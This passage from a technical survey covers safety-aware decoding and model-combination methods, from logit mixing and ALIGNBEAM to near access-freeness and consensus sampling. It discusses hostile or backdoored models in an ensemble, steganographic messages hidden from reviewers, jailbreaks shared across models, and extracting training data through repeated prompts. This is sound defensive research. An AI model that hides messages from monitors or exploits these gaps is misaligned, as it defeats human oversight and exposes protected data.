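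Small reductions in risk compound in the same way. If the reference produces H 10% of the time, and two experts that treat A and B equally each produce it 1% of the time, the combination produces it about 0.09% of the time. More generally, if no expert makes any harmful output more likely than the reference does, the combined risk is at most the reference's risk divided by the new normaliser. Developers who use this formula should therefore compare the probability of each harmful output under each expert and under the reference, as well as measuring each expert's overall risk.

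*Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale, 2026) studies experts that each change a separate part of the output and otherwise match the reference. In its simplest example, the reference copies a string of letters, one expert changes every A to B, another changes every C to D, and the combined model makes both changes. The paper proves that if the parts are statistically independent, the experts do not interfere, so each part has exactly the distribution that its own expert would give it. If an expert has a 1% risk of an error in its part, the combined model has the same risk in that part. The theorem does not rule out harm that arises only from several parts together, such as two harmless pieces of text that form a dangerous instruction.

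### Negative weights

Subtracting a model's logits gives that model a negative weight, so the product is divided by its probabilities. Developers do this to steer a model away from bad behaviour. Kumar and colleagues describe DExperts, a 2021 method that adds the logits of an expert and subtracts those of an "anti-expert", such as a model trained on toxic text.

Dividing by an anti-expert's probabilities favours outputs to which the anti-expert assigns low probability, even if they are also harmful. Suppose a base model gives a safe answer 94.9% of the time, a toxic one 5% and a different harmful one 0.1%. The anti-expert gives them 9.999%, 90% and 0.001%, because it has learned to produce toxic answers but has learned little about the other kind of harm. After dividing and rescaling, the toxic answer falls to about 0.05%. But the other harmful answer rises to about 91%, because the anti-expert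 gives it a hundredth of the probability that the base model does.

Blohm and Garg find the same instability in image generators, where dividing by a distribution can inflate regions in which it is close to zero. If there are infinitely many possible outputs, the total may be infinite, and the results then can't be rescaled into probabilities. If the subtracted model gives an output zero probability, the formula divides by zero. One safeguard is to consider only outputs that are sufficiently likely under a trusted model. Contrastive decoding, which subtracts a weaker model's log-probabilities, includes such a restriction.

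Giving a safe model a negative weight makes the outputs that model avoids more likely. Shi and colleagues found that harmlessness scores fell as the weight on their safety-tuned model became more negative.

### A safety reward is not a constraint

A product of policies can be unsafe even if it includes an expert trained on a safety reward. In the formula above, this reward is one term in a sum, so a large enough reward for something else can outweigh it. Suppose the reference policy produces a safe answer or H with equal probability. A safety-trained expert reduces the probability of H to 1%, and an expert trained to be helpful raises it to 99%. When both are combined at full weight, the two effects cancel, and the combination produces H half the time. Doubling the safety expert's weight brings H back to 1%, but adding a second, identical helpful expert raises it to 50% again.

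The trade-off also appears in real models. Shi and colleagues combined three language models, one tuned for coding, one for safety and one for general answer quality. With roughly equal weights, 0.01% of outputs were toxic on a standard test, and the combination scored 22 on a coding benchmark. With three quarters of the weight on the coding model, the coding score rose to 45 and toxicity rose to 0.58%. Toxicity was low in both cases, but it depended on weights that a user could change.

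With a constraint, the developer instead fixes the acceptable level of harm, which determines the weight on safety. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) sets expected-cost budgets for harmful behaviour. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) discusses methods that enforce a minimum safety score c while the model writes. At each step, these methods estimate how safe the response would be if the base policy completed it, and set the weight on safety so that the average estimate reaches c. If the average estimate reaches c at every step, the average score of complete responses is also at least c.

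These methods also limit only an average, so rare disasters remain possible. The weight is specific to the models in use, so if someone adds another expert to the product, the old weight may be too small and the developer has to recalculate it.

### When the formula is exact

Hamidieh and colleagues give conditions under which the reference-divided product is exactly the policy that training on a new reward would produce. The experts must share a reference model and a value of β, and each must be the true optimum for its reward. The new reward must be a weighted sum of the experts' rewards, and the system must sample whole responses from the product. A known difference in β is easy to correct by rescaling an expert's weight, but the other conditions often fail. For example, developers may train without a KL penalty or stop before reaching the optimum.

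Without a penalty on distance from the reference, the experts may not contain the information needed to find a good compromise between their rewards. Shi and colleagues give an example with four outputs. One expert always chooses output 1 and the other always chooses output 2, but each of these outputs is as bad under one reward as it is good under the other. One of the remaining two outputs is a good compromise and the other is worthless. Since neither expert ever produces output 3 or 4, their probabilities don't show which is the good one. A KL penalty prevents this by keeping every output's probability above zero, in proportion to the exponential of its reward.

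If the experts are close to their optimum, the product is too. Suppose the weights are positive and sum to 1, and each expert's log-probability for every output is within L of the ideal value. Each product of probabilities is then off by a factor of at most e^L, and so is the normaliser, so each output's final probability is off by a factor of at most e^(2L). With L = 0.1, a harmful output could be up to about 22% more likely than it should be, for example 1.22% instead of 1%. But the log-probabilities have to be this close for every output, including rare harmful ones that developers seldom see in samples.

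Rare outputs also make it harder to choose the weights. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that if their sample of scored responses misses a high-reward response, the prediction can be badly wrong without any change in their measure of fit. They have not tested whether the method predicts rare failures.

Their experiments also show that a similar reward does not guarantee similar behaviour. They combined experts trained on helpfulness and safety scores in three proportions, and each combination was closer to a policy trained directly on the combined reward than the reference model was. When the experts were trained on fixed pairs of better and worse responses, the combinations achieved most of the expected reward, but only 13 of 32 were closer to the directly trained policy than the reference model was.

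The condition about whole responses matters for robots too, because they choose one action at a time. Haarnoja and colleagues combine policies by averaging their Q-functions, which estimate the future reward of each action. This is equivalent to multiplying the action probabilities at each step. They prove that the loss in reward is limited if the policies are similar. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (Hunt, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) explains that the average overvalues actions that lead to states where the policies conflict, because it assumes that the robot can earn the best future reward of both policies at once. A robot might head for a narrow gap because one policy would go through it to reach the goal and the other would turn back in time.

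Hunt and colleagues derive an exact correction for two policies. It lowers an action's value more when the policies overlap less in the states that follow. The overlap in each state is the normaliser Z from the Hölder bound. The correction requires additional learning and is much harder to estimate for more than two policies. Methods that mix language models' logits usually omit it and only rescale the probabilities at each token.

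## Does mixing logits token by token keep a language model safe in practice?

In published tests, mixing a safety-trained model into another model's token choices greatly reduces harmful responses to common test prompts. The gains are much smaller on harder prompts, and in one test the mixing made an already safe model worse. None of these tests can rule out rare harms, and the bounds from the previous section help little because they weaken as responses get longer.

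### Rescaling at every token

Sampling whole responses from a product of experts requires the normaliser Z, a sum over every possible response. That sum has too many terms to compute, so decoders, the programs that turn a model's probabilities into text, work one token at a time instead. They multiply the models' probabilities for the next token, rescale the products to sum to 1, draw a token and repeat.

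Mixing logits token by token can give a different result from the sequence-level product, which multiplies the probabilities of whole responses. Suppose two models both begin with token X or token Y, each with probability 0.5. After X, both always give the same safe answer. After Y, they behave like Models 1 and 2, which favour different safe answers and each produce the harmful output H 1% of the time. Each model's overall risk is therefore 0.5%. A decoder that weights them equally picks Y half the time and then produces H with probability 4.8%, so its risk is 2.4%. The sequence-level product picks Y 17% of the time, and its risk is 0.83%. The models' disagreement after Y lowers the combined probability of every response that starts with Y, but it doesn't affect the decoder's choice of first token.

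In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) show that the same thing happens in a real model. They gave GPT-2 the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" and multiplied the probabilities to find physicists who were also authors. The token-level product gave too much weight to "a great guy", since "a" is a likely next word after either prompt, and too little to "Carl Sagan". They compared the scores of 200 completions with GPT-2's probabilities after a prompt for a favourite physicist and author. The correlation was 0.96 for the sequence-level product and 0.09 for the token-level product.

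Hamidieh and colleagues give an exact relation between the two distributions. Let Z₁, Z₂, …, Z_T be the decoder's normalisers at each token of a response y. Each one depends on the text so far. The decoder divides by all of them in turn, whereas the sequence-level product divides once by Z, so

p_seq(y) = p_tok(y) × (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T) / Z.

In the example, the normaliser is 1 at the first token and 0.208 after Y, and Z is 0.604. The probability of the response "Y, H" therefore falls from 2.4% to 2.4% × 0.208/0.604, or 0.83%. Since p_seq must sum to 1, Z equals the average of Z₁ × … × Z_T over responses drawn from the decoder.

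### How length weakens the bound

The Hölder bound also applies to the decoder, but with one normaliser for every token. If the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, then

risk of the decoder ≤ risk₁^w₁ × risk₂^w₂ / m,

where m is the smallest value of Z₁ × … × Z_T for any harmful response. Even models that nearly agree can make m small. Two models have a normaliser of about 0.98 if one gives two tokens equal probabilities and the other gives them 70% and 30%. If every normaliser is 0.98, the factor 1/m after 200 tokens is 1/0.98²⁰⁰, or about 57. Two models that each have a risk of 0.1% could then give a combined risk of up to 5.7%. If each has a risk of 1%, the bound is 57%, and beyond 228 tokens it exceeds 100%.

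Long responses also weaken the guarantee for the sequence-level product. If every normaliser is exactly 0.98, Z is also 0.98²⁰⁰ and the two distributions are identical. The decoder does worse when the normalisers vary, because its bound depends on the smallest value of Z₁ × … × Z_T among harmful responses, while the bound for the sequence-level product depends on the average. In the example, the smallest value is 0.208 and the average is 0.604.

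In *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) prove similar results for a simpler operation, in which a decoder discards unlikely tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The KL divergence between rescaling at every token and rescaling once over whole responses can grow in proportion to the maximum length. If the decoder always keeps at least 98% of the probability, the divergence after 200 tokens is at most 200 × log(1/0.98), or about 4.04, which corresponds to the same factor of 57 (e^4.04).

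### Does the difference matter?

Hamidieh and colleagues also used their formula to measure the difference. They weighted each of the decoder's responses by Z₁ × … × Z_T, which turns the responses into a weighted sample from the sequence-level product. They tested combinations of two, four and eight experts, at two strengths each, with 64 responses to each of 16 prompts. The distributions clearly differed. In the most extreme case, the KL divergence was 2.72, so a typical response from the decoder was about 15 times as likely under the decoder as under the product. However, the average reward differed between the decoder and the product by at most 0.03 standard deviations. In all six settings, the decoder was closer than the product to a model trained directly on the combined reward.

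This result provides little evidence about rare harms. The rewards were based on simple measures of the text, such as vocabulary diversity and readability, on which a harmful response could score as well as a safe one. Even if a reward penalised harm, its average could barely move when harmful responses became much more common. For example, if harmful responses score three standard deviations below the others and rise from 0.1% to 1% of responses, the average reward falls by only 0.027 standard deviations, which is no larger than the changes in the experiment. The samples were also small. In the most extreme setting, the weights were so uneven that the 64 responses per prompt carried about as much information as seven equally weighted ones.

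Experiments on the quality of ordinary text have given mixed results. Gareev and colleagues tested Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and found that rescaling at every token usually made text less repetitive and closer to human writing. Chan and colleagues found the opposite for products of models on tasks such as writing database queries, where closer approximations to the sequence-level product mostly went with more correct answers. Their sampler extends several partial responses at once, weights each one to correct for the per-token rescaling, and replaces low-weight responses with copies of high-weight ones. It approaches the sequence-level product as the number of partial responses grows. Neither group measured harmful responses.

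### From DExperts to safe anchors

Developers first combined models during decoding to control style and toxicity. DExperts (2021), the anti-expert method from the previous section, is an early example. Proxy tuning (2024) also adds and subtracts logits, but its purpose is to avoid training a large model. It trains a small model instead, then adds the resulting change in the small model's logits to the large model's logits.

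SafeDecoding (2024) applies the idea to harmful requests. As Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) explain in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, it fine-tunes a copy of the original model to be safer, then considers only tokens that both models rank highly. The score of each of these tokens is

P_original + α × (P_safer − P_original),

and the decoder rescales the scores into probabilities. It does this only for the first few tokens, and the original model writes the rest.

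When α is between 0 and 1, this formula averages probabilities, not logits. A token that the safer model gives zero probability can therefore still be chosen if the other model gives it some probability, whereas a product would rule it out. Restricting the choice to tokens that both models rank highly partly restores the safer model's ability to block an output, but only while the mixing lasts.

### Repairing fine-tuned models

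Fine-tuning a model for a specialist task can weaken its refusal behaviour, even if the training data are harmless. *ALIGNBEAM* (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) aims to restore it by mixing in predictions from an anchor, a small model that still has its safety training. Earlier methods required both models to have the same vocabulary, the list of tokens they build text from. ALIGNBEAM takes the anchor's 50 most likely tokens, converts them to text and looks up the same text in the specialist's vocabulary. It drops any token that the specialist would split into several, which happens about 12% of the time for models from different families. Like SafeDecoding, it then averages the two models' probabilities, although the paper calls this logit mixing.

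In the main tests, ALIGNBEAM starts three versions of each response, mixing the models for the first six tokens of each. The specialist then finishes each version alone, and a small language model picks the safest. The anchor is always Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The table shows the percentage of responses that a separate judge model rated harmful, without and with ALIGNBEAM, on 520 harmful prompts from the AdvBench test set and 167 from HarmBench.

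| Model | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| MedLlama-3-8B (medicine) | 41% → 1% | 65% → 11% |
| Finance-Llama3-8B (finance) | 22% → 2% | 36% → 9% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct (mathematics) | 53% → 9% | 58% → 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (general, no safety training) | 48% → 2% | 51% → 8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base (general) | 4% → 1% | 19% → 10% |

Most of the effect comes from the opening words. Mixing three tokens raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusals on AdvBench from 18% to 93%. Starting every response with a fixed refusal phrase is much simpler and worked about as well as ALIGNBEAM on this model. With the fixed phrase, the model gave harmful responses to 1% of AdvBench prompts and 8% of HarmBench prompts, and it refused only slightly more harmless requests.

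Because the specialist finishes the response, it has to keep refusing once a refusal has begun. After six mixed tokens, the mathematics model sometimes started to refuse and then gave the harmful answer anyway, so Chawla and colleagues extended the mixing to 20 tokens for that model. Switching between robot policies raises the same problem, because each policy must act safely from states it would never have reached alone.

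On WildJailbreak, a set of harder prompts, ALIGNBEAM helped much less. The share of Llama-3.1-8B's responses that the judge accepted rose only from 22% to 30%. For the finance model, counted refusals fell from 43% to 33%. The paper attributes this to a change in wording and says the judge found the responses safer, but in its full results the judge's score also fell, from 43.2% to 41.4%.

Adding a second safety-trained model can also make a model less safe. When Chawla and colleagues applied ALIGNBEAM to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already has safety training, the share of acceptable responses on WildJailbreak fell from 62% to 52%. Scores on the other harmful test sets changed by less than three percentage points. The anchor may be weaker on WildJailbreak prompts, but the paper gives no score for the anchor alone.

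The method for counting refusals also matters. The paper's main measure is whether a response contains any of 22 words and phrases, such as "I cannot" and "sorry". With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the anchor for the untrained Llama model, the judge rated 99.6% of the AdvBench responses harmless, but only 7% contained a word or phrase on the list.

### The cost in usefulness

ALIGNBEAM barely affected performance on specialist tasks. The mathematics model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 77.0% to 76.6%. The medical model's score on medical questions fell from 13.1% to 12.7%, although a score that low had little room to fall. These scores come from a faster version that produces one response instead of three, so the system tested wasn't quite the same as the one in the safety results. The faster version takes about twice as long as the original model, and the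 full version takes about five times as long.

The larger drawback is that the combined model refuses more harmless requests. For Llama-3.1-8B, refusals rose from 11% to 22% on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and from 10% to 26% on a smaller set of harmless prompts. LlamaGuard, a separate filter, refused 35% and 38% of these two sets, but it blocked nearly all the harmful AdvBench and HarmBench prompts and let fewer harmful responses through than mixing did on this model.

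A filter designed for a particular model may avoid much of this trade-off. *HyperSafe* (2026) describes a system that uses the changes fine-tuning made to a model's internal activity to generate a small classifier for that model. The system refuses prompts that the classifier flags as harmful and lets the fine-tuned model answer the rest. On fine-tuned models that were not used to develop the system, the rate of harmful responses fell from 19–31% to below 1%, while task accuracy stayed within 1% of the original on average. The models and tests differ from Chawla and colleagues', so the figures are not directly comparable. But this approach has a structural advantage over mixing, because the specialist never has to continue a refusal that another model started.

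In a direct comparison of two mixing methods on Qwen3-8B-Base, ALIGNBEAM did better than proxy tuning on most tests. On Sorry-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests, ALIGNBEAM raised the share of responses judged safe by 25 percentage points, while proxy tuning raised it by 13. On a set of 100 harmful prompts, proxy tuning did better by one point.

### Choosing the weight

For Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench refusals rose from 41% at an anchor weight of 0.1 to 81% at 0.25 and 94% at 0.5, then stayed about the same at 0.75. Refusals of harmless prompts that sound dangerous stayed between 18% and 20%. Chawla and colleagues conclude that the anchor's own caution determines how often the combined model refuses harmless requests. The experiment covers only one pair of models and does not test whether a weight of 0.5 would be enough for other pairs or against attackers who adapt to the defence.

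Wang and colleagues found no satisfactory fixed weight for a different pair of models. They used a 1.1-billion-parameter model to make Llama2-13b-chat stop even after it had begun a harmful response. With SafeDecoding's formula, a high weight on the small model made the large model much worse at mathematics, and a low weight gave too little protection. They instead adjust the method during the response. The small model proposes tokens, and the system tracks how often the combined distribution accepts them. Frequent acceptance suggests a harmless request, so the system relies mostly on tokens that are likely under both models. If many tokens are rejected, which suggests a harmful request, the system also considers tokens that are likely only under the small model, including refusals.

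If developers know how much they value helpfulness relative to safety, they can set the weights to match. Hamidieh and colleagues did this with the helpfulness and safety experts from the previous section, using weights of 50/50, 75/25 and 25/75. Both experts were versions of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and about half their training prompts were harmful requests. The combination typically diverged 58% as much as the reference model did from a model trained directly on the same weighted score. In this experiment and a similar one with other learned rewards, the combinations achieved 78% to 108% of the reward gained by direct training. But the paper does not report how often the combinations responded harmfully. The evaluation included only 150 harmful prompts, so even if none of the responses had been harmful, the true failure rate could still have been about 2%.

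The same arithmetic can also weaken safety, since mixing in a misaligned model can steer a safe one towards harmful responses.

The only method here with a proof for whole responses recalculates the weight at every token. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, combine a capable model that may reproduce copyrighted text with a weaker one trained only on openly licensed text. At each token, their decoder finds the distribution closest to the capable model's whose KL divergence from the safe model's stays within a budget. The solution is a weighted product,

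p ∝ p_safe^w × p_capable^(1 − w),

with w just large enough to meet the budget. The divergence of a whole response is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, so if the budgets add up to K, the combined system's total divergence from the safe model is at most K. The decoder can save unused budget for later tokens without breaking this limit.

In tests with prompts from 16 novels, the method removed at least 75% of the capable model's excess copying. At that level of protection, 53% of the claims in the combined system's biographies were correct, compared with 9% for the safe model alone. The guarantee is suited to preventing copying because a safe model is extremely unlikely to reproduce a long passage by chance. If the safe model gives a 100-token passage a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, a total budget of 20, the smallest that He and colleagues tested, limits the combined system's chance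 of copying the passage to about 9%.

The same budget of 20 gives almost no protection against harms that the safe model might occasionally produce. If the safe model's risk of causing a harm is more than about two in a billion, the budget allows the combined system to cause that harm every time. To guarantee that a 1% risk in the safe model stays below 2% in the combined system, the budget for the whole response must be about 0.004, which leaves the capable model almost no influence over the text.

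## Can models be combined so that the risk stays close to that of the safest?

Anchored decoding, the method of He and colleagues, needs one model that developers already trust. But developers often have several models and don't know which ones are safe, or each model is safe in a different respect. A mixture of the models has their average risk, and a product can be riskier than any of them. Two related methods do better by favouring outputs to which several models assign similar probabilities. They keep the risk within a known multiple of the safest models' risk. The multiple can be large, though, and keeping it small may make the system abstain often.

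### Near access-freeness

The older method concerns copyright. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare a model with a hypothetical one that never had access to a given work. They call a model p k-near access-free if, for every prompt, every copyrighted work C and every output y,

p(y) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y),

where safe_C is a model trained without C. Adding this up over all outputs that closely resemble C gives

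probability that p copies C ≤ 2^k × probability that safe_C produces a copy by chance.

If k is 10, copying can be about a thousand times as likely as it would be by chance. For a long passage, the probability is still negligible unless the prompt contains the passage and asks the model to repeat it.

Training a separate safe model for every work would be far too expensive, so Vyas and colleagues train only two. They split the training data in half so that each work appears in only one half, and train models q₁ and q₂ on the halves. At least one of the two has never seen any given work. The combined model takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each output and rescales:

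p(y) = min(q₁(y), q₂(y)) / Z.

Z is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of the two models' probabilities. Like the normaliser of a product, it measures how much the models overlap. Because the smaller probability can't exceed either one, p(y) is at most q₁(y)/Z and at most q₂(y)/Z. Whichever model is safe for a given work, the combined model is therefore at most 1/Z times as likely as that model to copy it, so k is log₂(1/Z). This bound scales with the smaller of the two models' risks, whereas the Hölder bound for a product scales with their geometric mean.

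For example, suppose two models each output a memorised work half the time and otherwise draw from the same distribution of original outputs. If neither model ever produces the other's memorised work, the combined model never produces either. Z is 0.5, so every original output becomes twice as likely, which is the most the bound allows. If a work appears in up to m items of training data, the same approach needs m + 1 models, so that at least one was not trained on it.

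A variant starts from a model trained on all the data. It draws an output from this model and accepts it only if the model gives it at most 2^k times the probability that each of the two half-data models does. Otherwise it draws again. If it accepts a fraction ν of its draws, an output's final probability is at most 2^k/ν times its probability under either half-data model. Vyas and colleagues tested this on an image generator whose training set included many copies of two particular pictures. With k set to 500, the procedure rejected 3.5% of the generator's images, and none of 2,000 accepted images resembled either picture. Even a factor of 2⁵⁰¹ leaves an exact copy very unlikely, because they estimate that a safe model would produce any particular image with a probability of around 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰. The estimate doesn't cover near-copies, which are more likely.

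For text, they applied the minimum rule token by token to two models with 350 million parameters each. The value of k averaged 0.23 bits per token, while the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the next token is, was about 3.2 bits. The combined model also predicted text slightly better than either model alone.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) uses a similar cap when developers have one safe policy and can measure the harm they want to limit. It caps each action's probability under an optimised policy at β times its probability under the safe one, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Developers use calibration data to choose a β that keeps the average harm below a chosen level. Near access-freeness doesn't require measuring harm, but its factor has to cover the worst case.

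Anchored decoding satisfies a weaker form of near access-freeness, which limits the average of log(p/safe) instead of its maximum. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026) shows that this limit can be too loose to rule out copying. A system that always recites a certain passage has a divergence from the safe model equal to the passage's surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of its probability under the safe model, so a budget at least that large permits the recitation. One of He and colleagues' settings allows a total of 600 over 200 tokens, which exceeds the surprisal of each of the 758 protected passages that Vijayavallabh tested. In practice, copying began only when the budget per token came close to the passage's surprisal per token. Smaller budgets prevented copying, including some that were too large to guarantee anything about a 50-token excerpt.

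### Consensus sampling

In the copyright setting, the developers know that at least one model has not seen each work. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* drops this assumption. Its authors, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, suppose that s of k models are safe and the rest may be hostile, and that nobody knows which are which. Their algorithm has to be able to draw outputs from each model and compute how likely each model is to produce a given output. It works as follows:

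1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output y from it.
2. Compute the probability of y under all k models.
3. Return y with probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k.
4. If y is rejected, go back to step 1. After R rejections, abstain.

If an output is likely under only one model, its average probability is high but its smallest probabilities are low, so the algorithm usually rejects it. With s = 1 and no limit on the number of rounds, the algorithm is equivalent to the minimum rule of Vyas and colleagues.

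The main theorem is that, for every set U of unsafe outputs, the algorithm's risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. The proof is short. Let f(y) be the average of all k probabilities of y and g(y) the average of the s smallest. In any one round, the algorithm draws y with probability f(y) and accepts it with probability g(y)/f(y), so it returns y with probability g(y). Over R rounds, the probability of returning y is at most R × g(y). Now take the s models with the lowest risk. For each output, the average of the s smallest probabilities can't exceed the average of these particular s models' probabilities. Adding this up over the outputs in U gives

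risk ≤ R × Σ g(y) ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models).

The bound only multiplies the risk, so if s models satisfy a hard constraint, the combined system does too. The proof doesn't depend on what the other k − s models do.

The example with outputs A, B and H shows the price. Models 1 and 2 favour different safe outputs, and for each of the three outputs the smaller of their two probabilities is 0.01. With k = 2 and s = 1, a single round works out like this:

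| | A | B | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of drawing it | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 |
| Probability of accepting it once drawn | 2% | 2% | 100% |
| Probability of returning it | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

At R = 1, the system abstains 97% of the time and has a risk of 1%. At R = 10, it abstains about 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰). The three outputs split the remaining 26% equally, so the risk is about 8.8%, below the bound of 10%. With no limit on R, the system always answers eventually, and a third of its answers are harmful.

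An equal mixture of the same two models always answers and has a risk of 1%. Consensus sampling does worse here because its guarantee has to hold whichever output is harmful. If A were the harmful output, Model 2 would be the safe model, with a risk of 1%. The mixture would then have a risk of 49.5% and the equally weighted product about 48%, while consensus sampling with R = 10 would still have a risk of 8.8%.

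Kalai and colleagues prove that no rule can improve on this trade-off in the worst case. Let Z be the sum of g(y) over all outputs, which is 0.03 in the example. A rule that always answers can't guarantee a multiple smaller than 1/Z, or about 33. This limit falls in proportion to how often the rule answers, so a rule that answers half as often can guarantee half the multiple. A rule with a better guarantee than consensus sampling must therefore abstain more often. Developers who know which outputs are harmful may be able to do better, but they could also block those outputs directly.

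### Outvoting a hostile model

Consensus sampling is most useful when the safe models largely agree and a minority of the others are hostile. Suppose a third model always produces H:

| | A | B | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| First safe model | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Second safe model | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Hostile model | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Median of the three | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Average of the two smallest | 0.20 | 0.245 | 0.01 |

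An equal mixture has a risk of 34%. Consensus sampling with s = 2 and R = 5 has a risk of 2.1% and abstains 4.8% of the time.

An even simpler rule is to rescale the values in the median row so that they sum to 1. This gives a risk of 0.01/0.90, or 1.1%. If most of the models are safe, a hostile minority can't push the median outside the range of the safe models' probabilities. Let Δ be the safe models' overlap, the sum over all outputs of the smallest probability that any of them gives. The paper proves that the median distribution's risk is at most the sum of the safe models' risks divided by Δ, a bound of 2.2% in this example. However, nobody knows an efficient way to sample from the median distribution when there are too many outputs to list. The guarantee also requires a safe majority. Consensus sampling's risk bound holds without one, although hostile models may then be able to make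 the system abstain every time.

When most of the models are safe, overlap also limits how often the system abstains. With three models, two of them safe, the probability of abstaining is at most (1 − Δ/2)^R. If Δ is 0.2, the system needs 29 rounds to bring this limit below 5%, and the risk bound rises to 29 times the safe models' average risk. That bound would be acceptable if their average risk were one in a million, but not if it were 1%.

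For this reason, the authors recommend the method mainly for harms that a safe model would almost never cause by accident, especially those that inspection can't reveal. One example is steganography, which hides a message in an ordinary-looking text or image. Reviewers may be unable to find the message, but the model that planted it gives that exact output a much higher probability than other models do. The authors also show that hostile models have little influence on a single response. The result is the same as if the system drew R outputs from the safe models and let the hostile ones either pick one or make the system abstain. With R + 1 options, the choice can convey at most log₂(R + 1) bits.

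Two small experiments agree with the theory. In a simulation with strings of 64 random bits, one of three sources contained a secret of up to 16 bits. Longer secrets were revealed less often, because the safe sources were less likely to produce them by chance. For a 16-bit secret and five rounds, the theorem limits the risk to about 0.01%, while an equal mixture would reveal the secret about a third of the time.

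In the other experiment, an image generator produced pictures for 30 prompts, and one of three sources hid a fictitious credit card number in its pictures. Consensus sampling never returned one of those pictures. It abstained on 37% of prompts at R = 1, 23% at R = 2, 10% at R = 3 and none at R = 4. With only 30 prompts, the true failure rate could be as high as 12%. The test was also easy because the two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the hostile source gave zero probability to everything except its own pictures. For such sources, the formula predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%, and the results are consistent with these rates given the small sample.

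### When safe models disagree, or fail together

Separately trained language models may overlap very little, especially in long responses. In the earlier example, the normaliser of the two models' product is 0.98 at every token. The smaller of two probabilities never exceeds their geometric mean, so the models' overlap on 200-token responses is at most 0.98²⁰⁰, or 1.8%. Consensus sampling with s = 1 would then need about 40 rounds to answer half the time, and with that many rounds its risk bound would be 40 times the safer model's risk.

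Real models may do better than this, since differences between them need not accumulate. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* notes that a good model continues a text's existing punctuation style, even one it would not have used otherwise. Overlap is also higher for short or tightly specified answers, such as yes or no, or a chemical formula. For longer texts, the paper suggests having large models write short hints for a small, trusted model, which then writes the response. Nobody has yet shown that this gives enough overlap for everyday use.

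Models can also agree on something harmful. Some jailbreaks, which are inputs that get round a model's safety training, work on many models at once. The theorem still holds for such a prompt, but it only limits the risk to R times a level that is already high. The method is better suited to backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular prompt sets off, because an attacker would have to plant the same one in more than k − s models.

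Tests of factual accuracy show how common shared errors can be. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) put questions to four models from different developers and measured how often their unanimous answers were right. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the models agreed 85% of the time, and 99.5% of those shared answers were right. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, only 77% of unanimous answers were right, and on the broader MMLU-Pro test only 70% were. The study compared final answers, not probabilities, and did not measure harm. But a developer who wants to assume that s models are safe on a given prompt needs evidence that they don't share the same weakness, and training them separately does not guarantee this.

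### Copying despite the guarantee

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) proves that near access-free models can still reproduce their training data word for word. One proof, which needs just one prompt, uses an artificial training method that stores each work in a table under a description of its ideas. If a prompt matches a description, the model returns the stored work; otherwise it behaves like an ordinary language model.

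Suppose the work is in the first half of the data and the prompt is the work's description. Model q₁ then returns the work with certainty. Model q₂, which was not trained on the work, gives it a tiny but nonzero probability. The smaller of the two probabilities is therefore zero for every other output, so rescaling raises the work's probability to 100%. The theorem of Vyas and colleagues still holds, but Z is so small that the permitted factor is very large. Consensus sampling avoids this failure by abstaining. With R rounds, it returns the work with a probability of at most R times q₂'s.

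Cohen's other proof applies even if k is small for every prompt. The safe model answers every question with a fair coin toss, so its answers reveal nothing about the training data. The near access-free model also tosses a coin, but biases it slightly toward the value of one bit of the training data, which the prompt selects. With k = 0.1, the coin shows the correct value 53.6% of the time. One toss reveals almost nothing, but about a thousand tosses determine the bit with 99% confidence. A user who repeats this for every bit can reconstruct all the training data.

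Near access-freeness limits each response separately, so over m responses the factor 2^k grows to 2^(km). The consensus sampling paper acknowledges the same weakness in its method. If one response is enough to cause harm, m prompts that each have a risk of at most ε under the safe models have a combined risk of at most m × R × ε. If the harm requires combining several responses, the factor can be as large as R^m. With R = 4, each response can convey up to 2.3 bits, so after 29 responses the bound no longer rules out leaking the whole 67-bit credit card number from the image experiment.

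Vijayavallabh calculates how quickly such a guarantee runs out for a simpler rule, which draws n responses from one safe model and returns the one that scores best. The rule makes any output at most n times as likely as it is under the safe model, however long the output is. With n = 64, a typical 50-token excerpt from a protected book is still extremely unlikely to appear in full in any of 10,000 responses. But if a user could collect the excerpt in pieces, and the scoring system favoured the right pieces, the guarantee would run out after 38 responses. The rule also can't do tasks that the safe model could never do.

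Cohen proposes a guarantee that comes from training rather than from combining models, and that covers everything a user does with a model, over any number of prompts. Differentially private training limits how much any single training item can affect the model. If each copyrighted work also influences at most one item, a user's risk of copying is at most a certain multiple of what it would be with a model trained without the work. That multiple grows with the number of works. It is about 30 million for 200,000 works at a typical privacy setting (ε = 5), so the guarantee is useful only to people who would almost never copy by accident.

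### Answering instead of abstaining

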